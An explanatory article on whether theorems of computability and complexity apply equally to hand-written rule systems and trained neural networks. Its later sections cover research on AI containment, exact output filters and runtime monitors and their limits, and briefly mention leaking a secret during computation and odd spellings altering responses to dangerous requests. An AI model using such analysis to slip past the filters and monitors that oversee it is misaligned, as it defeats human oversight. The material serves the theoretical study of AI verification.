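# Whether formal limits on computation apply equally to rule-based and learned AI systems

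## Rule-based systems, learned models and the theory of computation

The theory of computation is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies what step-by-step procedures can do and how much time and memory they need. Many of its central results are limits. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no mechanical method can tell, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is provable. Later theorems limit how quickly programs can solve certain problems and how much they can learn from a given number of examples. People build artificial intelligence (AI) systems in two main ways, by writing down rules and by training neural networks on data. A theorem that limits one kind of system applies to the other only if the other also satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

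A rule-based, or symbolic, system is a program that follows explicit symbolic rules, usually written by people. A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on parameters, numbers that a training procedure has fitted to data. Most learned models in current AI are neural networks. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that the basic design of these networks is old. In this design, weighted links connect simple units, each unit responds to the weighted sum of the signals it receives, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. Such systems are connectionist, meaning that their knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections.

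### One task done two ways

Suppose an office approves a request if conditions A and B both hold, or if condition C holds. A programmer can write that down directly:

approve if (A and B) or C

A network of threshold units can compute the same rule. Each condition has the value 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. A threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise. One unit, h, takes A and B as inputs, with weights of 1 and a threshold of 1, so it outputs 1 only when both conditions hold. An output unit takes h and C as inputs, with weights of 1 and a threshold of 0, so it outputs 1, for approval, when at least one of its inputs is 1. This network agrees with the written rule on all eight combinations of A, B and C, and unit h computes the clause "A and B".

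A single unit can give the same answers, though, if A, B and C connect to it with weights 1, 1 and 2 and it fires when their weighted total exceeds a threshold of 1. In this version, no component corresponds to "A and B".

A program can learn these weights from labelled cases. The perceptron rule, an early learning procedure for a single unit, starts with every weight and the threshold at 0 and goes through the cases one by one. After a wrong refusal, it adds each input to its weight and lowers the threshold by 1. After a wrong approval, it subtracts each input from its weight and raises the threshold by 1. If it takes the eight cases in the order of the table below, it makes its last correction on the eighth pass and ends with weights of 2, 1 and 3 and a threshold of 2.

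| A | B | C | Written rule | Hand-set total, A + B + 2C (approve above 1) | Learned total, 2A + B + 3C (approve above 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | approve | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | approve | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve | 4 | 6 |

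The learned unit is right in every case, but its weight for A is twice its weight for B, even though the two conditions have exactly the same role in the rule. The imbalance reflects the path that training took. Someone who read the weights as a statement of office policy would get the policy slightly wrong.

### Two contrasts that often run together

The approval rule is symbolic and the trained unit is connectionist, so they differ in what they consist of. They also differ in origin, because a person wrote the rule and a training procedure produced the unit. Discussions of AI tend to treat these two differences as one, because the most common systems are either symbolic and handwritten or connectionist and trained.

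| | Written by hand | Learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | the approval rule; expert systems | decision trees |
| Connectionist | the nets of McCulloch and Pitts; the unit with weights 1, 1 and 2 | the unit with weights 2, 1 and 3; large language models |

A decision tree is a set of nested if-then tests that an algorithm extracts from examples. Given the eight cases above, a standard tree-building algorithm first splits on C, the condition that best separates approvals from refusals. All four cases with C are approvals, and only one of the four without it is. The algorithm then splits the cases without C on A and B. The finished tree amounts to a rule that anyone can read, though no person wrote it: "if C, approve; otherwise, if A and B, approve; otherwise refuse".

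The opposite combination, a network designed by hand, is older. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, described idealised neurons that either fire or do not. Each fires when enough of its excitatory synapses are active and no inhibitory one is. The model has no numerical weights, so a designer makes an input count for more by giving it more synapses. A neuron with one synapse from A, one from B and two from C carries out the approval rule if it fires when at least two synapses are active.

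McCulloch and Pitts gave a method for constructing such nets "to order" from logical formulas. They used it to build a net, without any data, for an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment but only cold if contact lasts longer. The net's "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and was silent two steps earlier. Its "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps.

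They also considered learning, which they treated as a lasting change in a net's connections. They showed that any net whose synapses can change in this way has an equivalent net with fixed synapses and some extra loops, so the changes that underlie learning "in no way affect the conclusions" of the formal treatment. In the perceptron example, anyone could type the numbers 2, 1, 3 and 2 into a fresh unit, and no test of the two units would show which one had been trained.

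### Turing machines and the Church–Turing thesis

To state limits on "any program", mathematicians need a definition of a program that does not depend on a particular computer or programming language. The usual one is the Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Each square is blank or holds a symbol. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a finite table specifies which symbol to write, which direction to move and which state to enter next. For example, a machine with two states can write 0 and 1 alternately forever. In the first state it writes 0, moves right and enters the second state; in the second it writes 1, moves right and returns to the first.

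A function is computable if some Turing machine produces its value for every input, however long that takes and however much tape it uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that the definition sets no limit on time or memory so that no function counts as uncomputable merely because a machine ran out of either. A proof that a function is uncomputable therefore holds however much time and memory a machine has. A computable function may still be impossible to compute in practice, since some would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide.

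The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out every mechanical method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023) sets four conditions for such a method: it consists of finitely many exact instructions, it reaches its result in finitely many steps, a person could in principle carry it out with paper and pencil, and it demands no insight or ingenuity from that person. Nobody can prove the thesis outright, because the idea of a mechanical method is informal. The case for it is that very different formal definitions, including Church's lambda calculus and the theory of recursive functions, turned out to define the same class of functions as Turing's, and that nobody has found an intuitively mechanical procedure that a Turing machine cannot carry out.

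A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Only a question with infinitely many cases can be undecidable. For any finite set of cases, a list of the correct answers serves as an algorithm, even if nobody knows what those answers are.

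### Why a trained network is a program

A network's forward pass is the calculation of its output from its input. For the trained approval unit, it consists of three multiplications, two additions and a comparison with the threshold. A layer of a thousand units with a thousand inputs each needs a million multiplications, followed by additions and a simple function applied to each total. Large models stack many such layers and add other operations, all ordinary arithmetic. The whole calculation is a finite list of exact steps that a patient clerk could work through on paper without understanding the subject of the question, so it meets all four conditions for a mechanical method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly lists ChatGPT and Siri among the programs that implement effective methods.

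A learned model can be called a program even though no one wrote its instructions, because a program can itself be data. Turing's work of 1936 shows how. He designed a universal machine, a single Turing machine that can imitate any other. He encoded the rule table of the machine to be imitated as a string of letters and placed it on the universal machine's tape next to the data, so that the program could be compared, copied and erased like any other text. De Mol (2025), in *Notes to Turing Machines*, traces the logical design of the stored-program computer to this idea. A neural network is organised in the same way. The software that runs it is short and hand-written, and would run any other network of the same shape equally well. The weights are data that this software reads, and changing them changes what the combined system computes. Training is also a program. The perceptron rule, for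 example, takes labelled cases as input and returns four numbers.

Language models usually choose each next token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, but this does not let them exceed the limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a Turing machine that may choose arbitrarily among several next moves still computes only the Turing-computable functions. A network's weights do not let it exceed the limits either, because an actual computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, and all the weights together make up a finite file. Mathematical accounts, by contrast, often treat weights as real numbers with infinitely many digits, and such a number can encode information that no Turing machine could generate.

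### The cost of an answer: P and NP

Many decidable questions take a large number of steps to answer. Complexity theory studies how that number grows with the length n of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

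Satisfiability, the classic member of NP, is the problem of deciding whether a formula made of "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some assignment of true and false to its variables. The approval rule is satisfiable, and setting C to true is enough to show it. For a long formula, a satisfying assignment is still easy to check but may be very hard to find. A table of all combinations has 2ⁿ rows for n variables, and no known method avoids exponential growth in running time on every formula. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Problems at least as hard as satisfiability are called NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, and claims that a problem has no fast algorithm usually assume this.

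The difficulty carries over from formulas to networks. A threshold unit can compute "and" (weights 1 and 1, threshold 1), "or" (weights 1 and 1, threshold 0) and "not" (weight −1, threshold −1). Replacing each operator in a formula with the matching unit gives a network of about the same size, so a fast way to find out whether some input makes a given network output 1 would also solve satisfiability quickly. The same question is easy for a single threshold unit, because it is enough to switch on only the inputs with positive weights and check whether the total exceeds the threshold. The layering of units makes the problem hard, whether the weights came from a person or from training.

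### Whether networks implement symbol systems

If trained networks contained symbol systems, the difference between rule-based and learned systems would be smaller than it looks. The dispute over this began in 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism as a theory of the mind. They argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". In a symbolic system the thought is a structure with separate parts for John, Mary and loving, so a system that can build one arrangement can build the other. A network might represent the first sentence without representing its parts, and then nothing guarantees that it can represent the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks could implement a symbolic mind, as *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) recounts.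 They were asking which theory explains systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this question with a language of four sentences. A mind that stored them as a list would behave perfectly, but the list would not explain why every such mind has all four sentences and never three. According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kenneth Aizawa replied that symbols alone don't guarantee systematicity either, since a Turing machine that works on structured symbols need not be able to form every rearrangement of them. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that a symbolic system can have such gaps, but argue that it is systematic by default and has gaps only if its designer adds special restrictions.

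Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern networks, judged by the standards applied to people, show the abilities that once seemed to require symbols. Large language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, such as a proof in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues grant that a gap remains, because misspellings or odd capitalisation can still change how a model responds to a dangerous request. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a small network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained in 2023 on invented languages, where nonsense words stand for coloured discs or for operations such as "repeat three times". On 100 random test strings, each tried with every pairing of words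 and colours, the network was always right on 51, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. It had trained on outputs of two to eight discs, and it could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once. These failures undercut the claims made for that network, but they give little support to Goodale and Mascarenhas's wider verdict on current networks with generic architectures. Their paper's only figure for a large language model is 58% on the same task, for GPT-4, which also dates from 2023. They also object that good behaviour, however broad, does not explain why a system must be systematic. This objection does not depend on test scores, and Griffiths and colleagues leave open how far networks produce their behaviour by implementing symbols.

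The dispute makes no difference to most theorems about computation, since a network is a program whether or not it has symbols inside. It matters more for explaining a network, because an explanation can refer to recognisable symbolic parts if the network has them, such as unit h in the two-unit approval network.

### Three questions about any limit

A formal limit applies in principle only to systems that meet the conditions of its theorem. The approval rule and the approval unit each accept only eight possible inputs, so anyone can settle any question about their outputs by trying all eight, and undecidability does not apply to either. It can apply to a rule language that allows unlimited repetition, or to a network in a loop with a memory that can grow without end.

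Checking every combination of 300 yes-or-no conditions, rather than three, means checking 2³⁰⁰ cases, or roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is possible in principle but infeasible in practice. However, an NP-hard problem can still be easy on the instances that people meet, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Rule bases and networks may well differ in how hard they are to check in practice, since a set of rules that people wrote and maintain is usually far smaller than a model with billions of weights. That difference comes from how people use the two kinds of system, and a rule base with a billion clauses would lose the advantage of being small.

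Some formal limits depend on how a system was made. A lower bound on the number of examples a learner needs applies to a decision tree learned from examples, even though people can read the tree, but not to a rule that someone wrote by hand. An undecidability theorem concerns what a finished program does, however the program was made. If such a theorem covers the learned unit with weights 2, 1 and 3, it also covers an identical unit that someone typed in by hand.

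## Undecidable questions about rule bases and networks

People who rely on a program want to know in advance what it will do, such as whether it will always finish or whether it will ever approve a request it should refuse. Eight trials are enough to answer any such question about the approval rule or the approval unit, but no method can answer these questions for programs in general. The details of the proof show which systems it covers.

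### The halting problem

Suppose that someone had written a program H that solves the halting problem. H takes two inputs, the text of a program p and an input x for p. It always finishes, and it answers "halts" if p would stop on x and "loops" if p would run forever. A programmer could then use H as a component of another program, D, which takes the text of any program p and does the following:

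1. Run H on p, with p's own text as the input x.
2. If H answers "halts", go into an endless loop. If H answers "loops", stop.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "halts" and halts if H outputs "loops". H is wrong in both cases, so no program can correctly determine in every case whether a program halts.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, in which each entry records whether that row's program halts on that column's text. The diagonal entries record whether each program halts on its own text, and D does the opposite of every one of them. D therefore differs from every row in at least one place, which is a contradiction because the table has a row for every program.

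The argument relies only on the fact that programs can read the text of other programs, contain other programs as components, and loop. It therefore applies however H works inside. If H were a neural network trained on millions of programs until it seemed to predict halting perfectly, D would still call it and do the opposite of what it predicted.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to AI safety. Suppose a verifier could read the code of any AI model and determine whether all its outputs are acceptable. A developer could build a model that contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on the model's own code, and then contradicts the verdict. The model would produce an unacceptable output for at least one input if the verdict is "acceptable", and only acceptable outputs if it is "unacceptable".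 The model needs access to its own code, but a programmer can make any program reproduce its own text.

Running a program until it stops confirms that it halts. But a program that is still running after a year may stop the next day or never, and no general method can determine which.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result by proving that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It is semantic if it depends only on a program's output for each input, including whether the program gives an output at all. For example, approving at least one request is a semantic property, but having fewer than a hundred lines is not, and can be decided by counting the lines.

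Take "approves at least one request" as the example. A program that loops on every input lacks this property, and the approval rule, here called g, has it. Given any program p and any input x, a programmer can write a new program q:

on any request y, run p on x and discard the result, then apply g to y

Writing q requires only joining the texts of p, x and g, not running q. If p halts on x, q finishes its first step and then answers every request as g would, so it has the property. If p does not halt on x, q never answers any request, so it lacks the property. Applying a method that decides the property to q would therefore decide whether p halts on x. No method can do that for every p and x, so no method decides the property.

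This kind of proof is called a reduction because it turns every case of one problem into a case of another. It works for any property that the always-looping program lacks, if g is replaced with a program that has the property. If the always-looping program has the property, as it does with "never approves a request", the same proof applies to the opposite property, and a method for deciding either one would decide both.

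### Whether learned systems escape

Rice's proof takes an arbitrary program p and builds a program q that runs p and, if p halts, gives the same answers as a known program g. The proof needs an unrestricted class of programs, because the class must contain both p and q. A class that contains only lists of eight answers contains neither. The property must also be semantic, meaning that it depends only on a program's answers, because q has a different text from g and takes longer to reach the same answers. The proof therefore doesn't work for a property that depends on text or running time, such as "stops on input x within 1,000 steps". Running the program for 1,000 steps decides that property.

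Neither condition refers to rules or data. A trained network is a program, so the theorem covers any class of networks rich enough to contain q, even though a network estimates from statistical patterns and does not deduce anything from axioms.

A learned system might also be used to judge other programs. The theorem allows such a system to be right about nearly every program that people write, which may be all they want in practice. It cannot be right about all programs, and correcting individual errors will not change that. If a system always gave an answer and erred on only finitely many programs, adding a list of corrections would make it perfect, which the theorem rules out. So any system that always gives an answer errs on infinitely many programs, whether it consists of written rules or trained weights.

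Letting the judge toss coins does not help either. Suppose it always finishes and gives the right verdict on every program with probability above one half. A program that uses no chance could then follow every possible sequence of tosses, add up the probabilities and return the likelier verdict. It would always be right, which is impossible. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) applies this argument to programs that filter a language model's outputs. If no algorithm can decide which outputs a policy forbids, every randomised filter is wrong at least half the time on some output.

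### Memory and loops

The proofs apply to systems that can store any amount of information and repeat steps without limit. Some rule languages allow this and others do not. In Prolog, a programming language from the early 1970s, a program consists of facts and if-then rules. Datalog is a restricted relative of Prolog designed for querying databases. Both allow a rule to refer to itself, as in this Datalog definition of an ancestor:

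X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y

X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of some Z, and Z is an ancestor of Y

If the database lists 1,000 people, there are a million possible facts of the form "X is an ancestor of Y". The system applies the rules in rounds and stops when a round adds no new facts, so it runs for about a million rounds at most. Every Datalog program halts because its rules can't create new names, which limits it to a finite number of possible facts.

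Prolog rules can also build new terms out of old ones. From "0 is a number" and "if X is a number, so is s(X)", the system can derive s(0), s(s(0)) and so on without end. Nested terms of this kind can hold the contents of a Turing machine's tape. The two-state machine that writes 0 and 1 alternately forever becomes two rules:

if the machine reaches state one with tape T, it reaches state two with tape add(0, T)

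if the machine reaches state two with tape T, it reaches state one with tape add(1, T)

If the machine's head also moves left, the translation needs another term for the squares to the right of the head but otherwise works the same way. The halting problem then becomes the question of whether a certain fact follows from the rules, so no algorithm can answer every Prolog query correctly. Prolog programs are as easy for people to read as Datalog programs, but that doesn't make their queries decidable.

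Some neural network systems are also guaranteed to halt, while others are not. A single forward pass always halts, and Melo and colleagues point out that a recurrent network does too if it runs for a fixed number of steps. An agent is a model in a loop that can write to an external memory, read it back and continue. If the memory is unlimited, such a system can simulate any Turing machine, and no algorithm can decide for every agent and task whether the agent will finish.

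Some questions about programs are undecidable even when every program considered is guaranteed to halt. Given any program p, we can write a second program that, on a request n characters long, runs p for n steps and approves the request if p has halted by then. The second program always halts, but it approves some request exactly when p halts, so no algorithm can decide in general whether such a program ever approves a request. Amer and colleagues use the same construction to show that no algorithm can determine from a filter's code whether it blocks everything it should, even when all the filters halt. The difficulty arises because there is no limit on the length of inputs. It also arises in Datalog, where every query on a given database terminates, but no algorithm can tell for every pair of programs whether they agree on all databases, however large.

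| | Rule-based example | Learned example | Questions about all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always halts, limited inputs | Datalog rules with one fixed database | one forward pass with a fixed context length | decidable |
| Always halts, inputs of any length | Datalog rules with databases of any size | an agent that must stop after n steps on an input of n tokens | some are undecidable |
| May run forever, unlimited memory | Prolog | an agent with unlimited memory | undecidable if semantic and non-trivial |

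### Systems of finite size

Every actual computer has a finite memory, so one might object that undecidability never affects a real system. Strictly speaking, that is correct. Take a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens, and ask whether any input leads it to choose a particular forbidden token next. The number of inputs of full length is

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

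and the shorter ones hardly add to it. A program could run the model on each of these inputs and look at the result. It would finish with the right answer, so the question is decidable.

Checking a network on every possible input would take far too long to be useful. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. If every one of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had checked 10¹⁸ inputs a second since the Big Bang, together they would have covered only about 4 × 10¹¹⁵. Rule bases can have the same problem. An input of 1,000 tokens carries about 15,610 bits, so a rule base with 15,610 yes-or-no conditions has about as many cases. Other methods may need far fewer steps than enumeration, but if P and NP differ, the worst case remains hard for both rules and networks.

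A similar argument covers loops. A computer with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states. If it receives no new input and has not stopped after 2ᴹ steps, it has been in some state twice and will repeat itself forever. Simulating the computer and counting its steps takes only about twice its memory. The main obstacle is the number of steps, since 2ᴹ is about 10²⁴⁶⁶ for one kilobyte. Melo and colleagues overstate the memory required when they conclude that checking a computer takes a much larger computer, whose own properties only a still larger one could check.

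Testing a random sample of inputs takes far less computation than testing all of them, but it cannot show that a system never fails. If a million randomly chosen inputs all pass, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three inputs in a million fail. With 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs, that still allows up to about 3 × 10⁴⁶⁹³ failures. If exactly one input fails, a trillion tests have about one chance in 10⁴⁶⁸⁷ of finding it. Sampling can still support a claim about how often a system fails under the conditions of the test, which is often what its users need to know.

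### Predicting whether a machine will do harm

The best-known application of these theorems to AI concerns machines far more intelligent than people. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) asked whether a safety check could determine, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm humans. Their proof, a reduction like Rice's, uses a program that simulates an arbitrary Turing machine T on an input I and then carries out a harmful routine. The simulation itself is harmless, so the program causes harm if and only if T halts on I. A perfect safety check would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

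Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligent machines by assuming that any such machine must be able to simulate every Turing machine and that its programming language includes at least one harmful operation. They define containment as a control program that lets the machine act if and only if no harm would result, and they conclude that no algorithm can provide it. They allow for approximate checks with an arbitrarily small error rate. The Max Planck Society presented the result to the public under the headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which omits that qualification. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) goes further, arguing from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave unpredictably.

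The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge disputed the strong reading within weeks. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers need to verify particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and researchers have verified a whole operating system. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also argues that developers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs as subroutines.

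The point about particular programs is not enough by itself, because a single program with unlimited inputs can raise an undecidable question. The harmful program in the proof is one fixed program, with T and I as its inputs. But the assumption that Alfonseca and colleagues make about superintelligent machines is also too weak for their conclusion. A machine with the full power of a universal machine could simulate any Turing machine on request, yet contain no harmful instruction and be harmless on every input. Their conclusion needs a machine that does harm depending on how a simulation turns out, and a machine can run simulations without doing this. The same gap exists between powerful models and unpredictable ones in the 2026 paper. Undecidability means that no one method works for every system in a class, but many systems in the class may still be easy to predict.

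Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, which depend on a program's input-output behaviour. Alfonseca and colleagues omit this condition when they apply the theorem to "any non-trivial property" and infer that no algorithm can decide whether a machine is intelligent. Without the condition the theorem is false, since having exactly ten internal states is a non-trivial property that anyone can check. Fox suspects that intelligence is not semantic either. If ChatGPT had needed a year for each reply, people might not have called it intelligent, however good the replies were. Any program has slower equivalents that give the same outputs, so a property that requires speed cannot be semantic. Fox makes a similar point about containment, since a machine might write a secret on its tape, erase it and then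 give a harmless answer. An observer watching the tape would learn the secret even though the output never contained it.

This is a valid objection to the use of Rice's theorem, but it leaves the larger question open, as Fox acknowledges. He conjectures that intelligence depends on running time, and his point about containment relies on a definition that counts leaks during the computation as well as in the output. He does not show that either trait is decidable. He also accepts that harmlessness, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, is semantic and therefore undecidable. Adding a speed requirement would not make it decidable, at least if the time allowed grows enough with the input to permit the following simulation. For any program p, we can write another program that, on an input of length n, runs p for n steps and does harm if p has stopped by then. The new program is always fast, and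 it is harmful on some input exactly when p halts, so deciding whether it is "fast and never harmful" would decide whether p halts. A fixed time limit would make the property decidable, because a program that must stop within 1,000 steps can read at most 1,000 symbols, which leaves only finitely many cases to check.

### Building from parts that halt

If no method can check arbitrary programs, developers can restrict themselves to programs that need no such check. Melo and colleagues propose starting with a finite set of components that provably have a desired property and a finite set of ways to combine them that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and infinitely many such systems exist. Halting is the simplest example. Additions, multiplications and activation functions all finish, so a finite stack of them finishes too. Datalog also guarantees halting by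 restricting the rules it allows.

A language that guarantees halting always leaves out some programs that would have halted, as another diagonal argument shows. Suppose an algorithm can list all the programs in such a language, each of which halts on every input and returns a number. Define a function whose value at n is one more than the output of the nth program on input n. This function is computable, but no program in the language computes it. Designers may be glad to accept this limit, since few practical tasks need the missing functions.

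If a model is certain to halt, Melo and colleagues can control its outputs without analysing it, by adding a judge function that checks each input and output. If the judge accepts the output, the system returns it. Otherwise the system returns a substitute that the judge is known to accept. The simplest version keeps a confidence score between 0 and 1, whatever number the network produces. The judge accepts what the combined system returns on every input, but the system takes longer to run and some of its answers are less useful. Melo and colleagues regard defining the judge as the main practical difficulty. The judge must also be an algorithm that always halts with an answer, and no such algorithm exists for some policies.

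### When an exact filter exists

In a November 2026 preprint, Amer and colleagues identify the policies for which an exact guard is possible. They treat a language model as a program that turns a prompt and a random seed into a finite string. A policy is a set of forbidden strings. A guard is a program that always finishes and either blocks or passes each output. It is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes all others. If the model can produce every finite string in response to some prompt, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

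An algorithm that decides the policy is itself an exact guard, which proves one half of the claim. For the other half, if an exact guard exists, an algorithm can use it to decide whether any string w is forbidden. The algorithm tries every combination of prompt and seed in turn until the model produces w, which must happen eventually because the model can produce every string. It then gives the guard that prompt together with w, and the guard's verdict shows whether w is forbidden.

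If a policy is undecidable, every guard errs on infinitely many outputs, because if it erred on only finitely many, a finite list of corrections would make it exact. A guard that blocks every forbidden output must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof does not depend on how the guard works, so it covers both handwritten rules and a second language model. Amer and colleagues describe several of their results as close to known ones, and the main proof is short enough for readers to check.

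Whether a policy is decidable depends on what it forbids. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, because a simple program can scan the text for them. A ban on exactly the false statements of arithmetic is undecidable by Gödel's theorem, but it becomes decidable if the statements involve addition and no multiplication. A ban on programs that would perform a harmful action is also undecidable. Amer and colleagues prove this by adapting Rice's theorem to the actions programs perform, since a program can do damage without ever returning a result. Their proof uses a program that performs no action where the standard proof uses one that loops forever.

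The theorem does not cover a model whose outputs have a maximum length. Such a model has only finitely many possible outputs, so an exact guard exists for it, even if that guard is just a list of the right verdicts. But if the outputs are programs, running them all will not show which are harmless, because some may never stop. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy no algorithm can take the maximum length and construct the corresponding guard. Even a particular finite list can be hard to complete. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, determined only in 2024 which Turing machines with five states and two symbols halt when they start on a blank tape. The longest-running machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps.

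A guard that errs on infinitely many strings may also err very rarely. The theorem concerns the number of strings a guard misjudges, and it sets no positive lower bound on the guard's average error. Under any fixed probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of strings accounts for, say, 99.9% of the probability. A guard that passes the permitted strings in that set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it blocks a permitted one at most 0.1% of the time. Such a guard exists for every policy, but if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can build the guard for every finite set. If one could, running it on a set containing one string would reveal whether that string was permitted.

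Some harms can also be prevented without predicting them. Amer and colleagues consider a monitor that watches a program as it runs and stops it just before it performs any action on a list of harmful ones. The monitor prevents every listed action and never interferes with a program that would not have performed one. It therefore prevents harmful actions that no algorithm can always predict, as the reduction of Alfonseca and colleagues shows. The monitor must be able to observe and stop every action, and someone must be able to list the harmful actions in advance. If the harm lies in the content of a text that the program delivers, the monitor must check the text before delivery, and it can do so without error only if the policy on texts is decidable.

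## What rule systems and neural networks can compute

A system is Turing complete if, given enough memory and time, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Prolog is Turing complete and Datalog is not, although both consist of if-then rules. Some neural networks are Turing complete and others are not, depending on details such as how many bits a network stores for each number and whether it can write down intermediate results.

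### A stack inside a number

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries its units' values from each step to the next. In the standard mathematical model, each unit computes a weighted sum of the current input and the previous values of all the units. The unit's new value is this sum, except that a sum below 0 becomes 0 and a sum above 1 becomes 1.

Such a network can simulate a Turing machine, even though its number of units is fixed and the machine's tape is unlimited. *Turing computability with neural nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) described a network of fewer than 100,000 units that simulates a universal Turing machine, though exponentially more slowly than the machine itself. *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proved that networks can simulate every Turing machine in linear time and that about 1,000 units are enough for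 a universal one.

Their method stores the tape in the digits of the units' values. A stack is a memory in which a program can add a symbol on top (push) or remove the top symbol (pop). Two stacks can replace a tape if one holds the symbols to the left of the head and the other holds the scanned symbol and everything to its right. To move the head one square to the right, the program pops a symbol from the right-hand stack and pushes it onto the left-hand one. A stack of bits b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, with b₁ on top, becomes the number

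q = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/4² + (2b₃ + 1)/4³ + …

An empty stack has the value 0. The stack 1, 0 has the value 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. A few units can then carry out every stack operation:

- **Read the top symbol:** compute 4q − 2 and clip it. For 13/16 this gives 5/4, which becomes 1.
- **Pop:** compute 4q − (2 × top + 1). For 13/16 this gives 13/4 − 3 = 1/4, the value of a stack that holds only a 0.
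- **Push a bit b:** compute q/4 + (2b + 1)/4. Pushing 1 onto 1/4 gives 13/16 again.
- **Test for an empty stack:** compute 4q and clip it. The result is 0 for an empty stack and 1 for any other.

The formula uses base 4 to leave gaps between the possible values. If the top symbol is 0, q lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and if it is 1, q is at least 3/4. In ordinary binary, 0.0111…1 is almost equal to 0.1000, so a clipped weighted sum could not reliably separate the two. Bodén and Blair (2001), in *Learning the dynamics of embedded clauses*, call the encoding fractal because the same pattern of gaps recurs at every scale.

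Other units, with values of 0 or 1, record the machine's internal state. To apply an operation only when a state unit s has the value 1, the network computes the operation's result v and then clips v + s − 1. This leaves v unchanged if s is 1 and gives 0 if s is 0. A designer can translate the machine's whole rule table into fixed weights this way.

In binary, 13/16 is 0.1101, where 11 stands for the symbol 1 and 01 for the symbol 0. Every push adds two bits. A 64-bit fraction can hold 32 symbols, and the next push shifts the bottom symbol out. The proof therefore needs unlimited precision. A network that stores p bits for each of its N units has at most 2ᴺᵖ states, so it is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. No finite automaton can check whether the brackets in a text of any length balance, because it would have to keep track of arbitrarily many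 open brackets. A written program with Np bits of memory has the same limit.

### Networks with uncomputable weights

The 1992 proof uses rational weights. In *Analog computation via neural networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) allowed any real number as a weight and concluded that the resulting networks exceed Turing machines. Given exponential time, the networks have unbounded computational power. Their power is limited in polynomial time, but they can still compute things that no Turing machine can.

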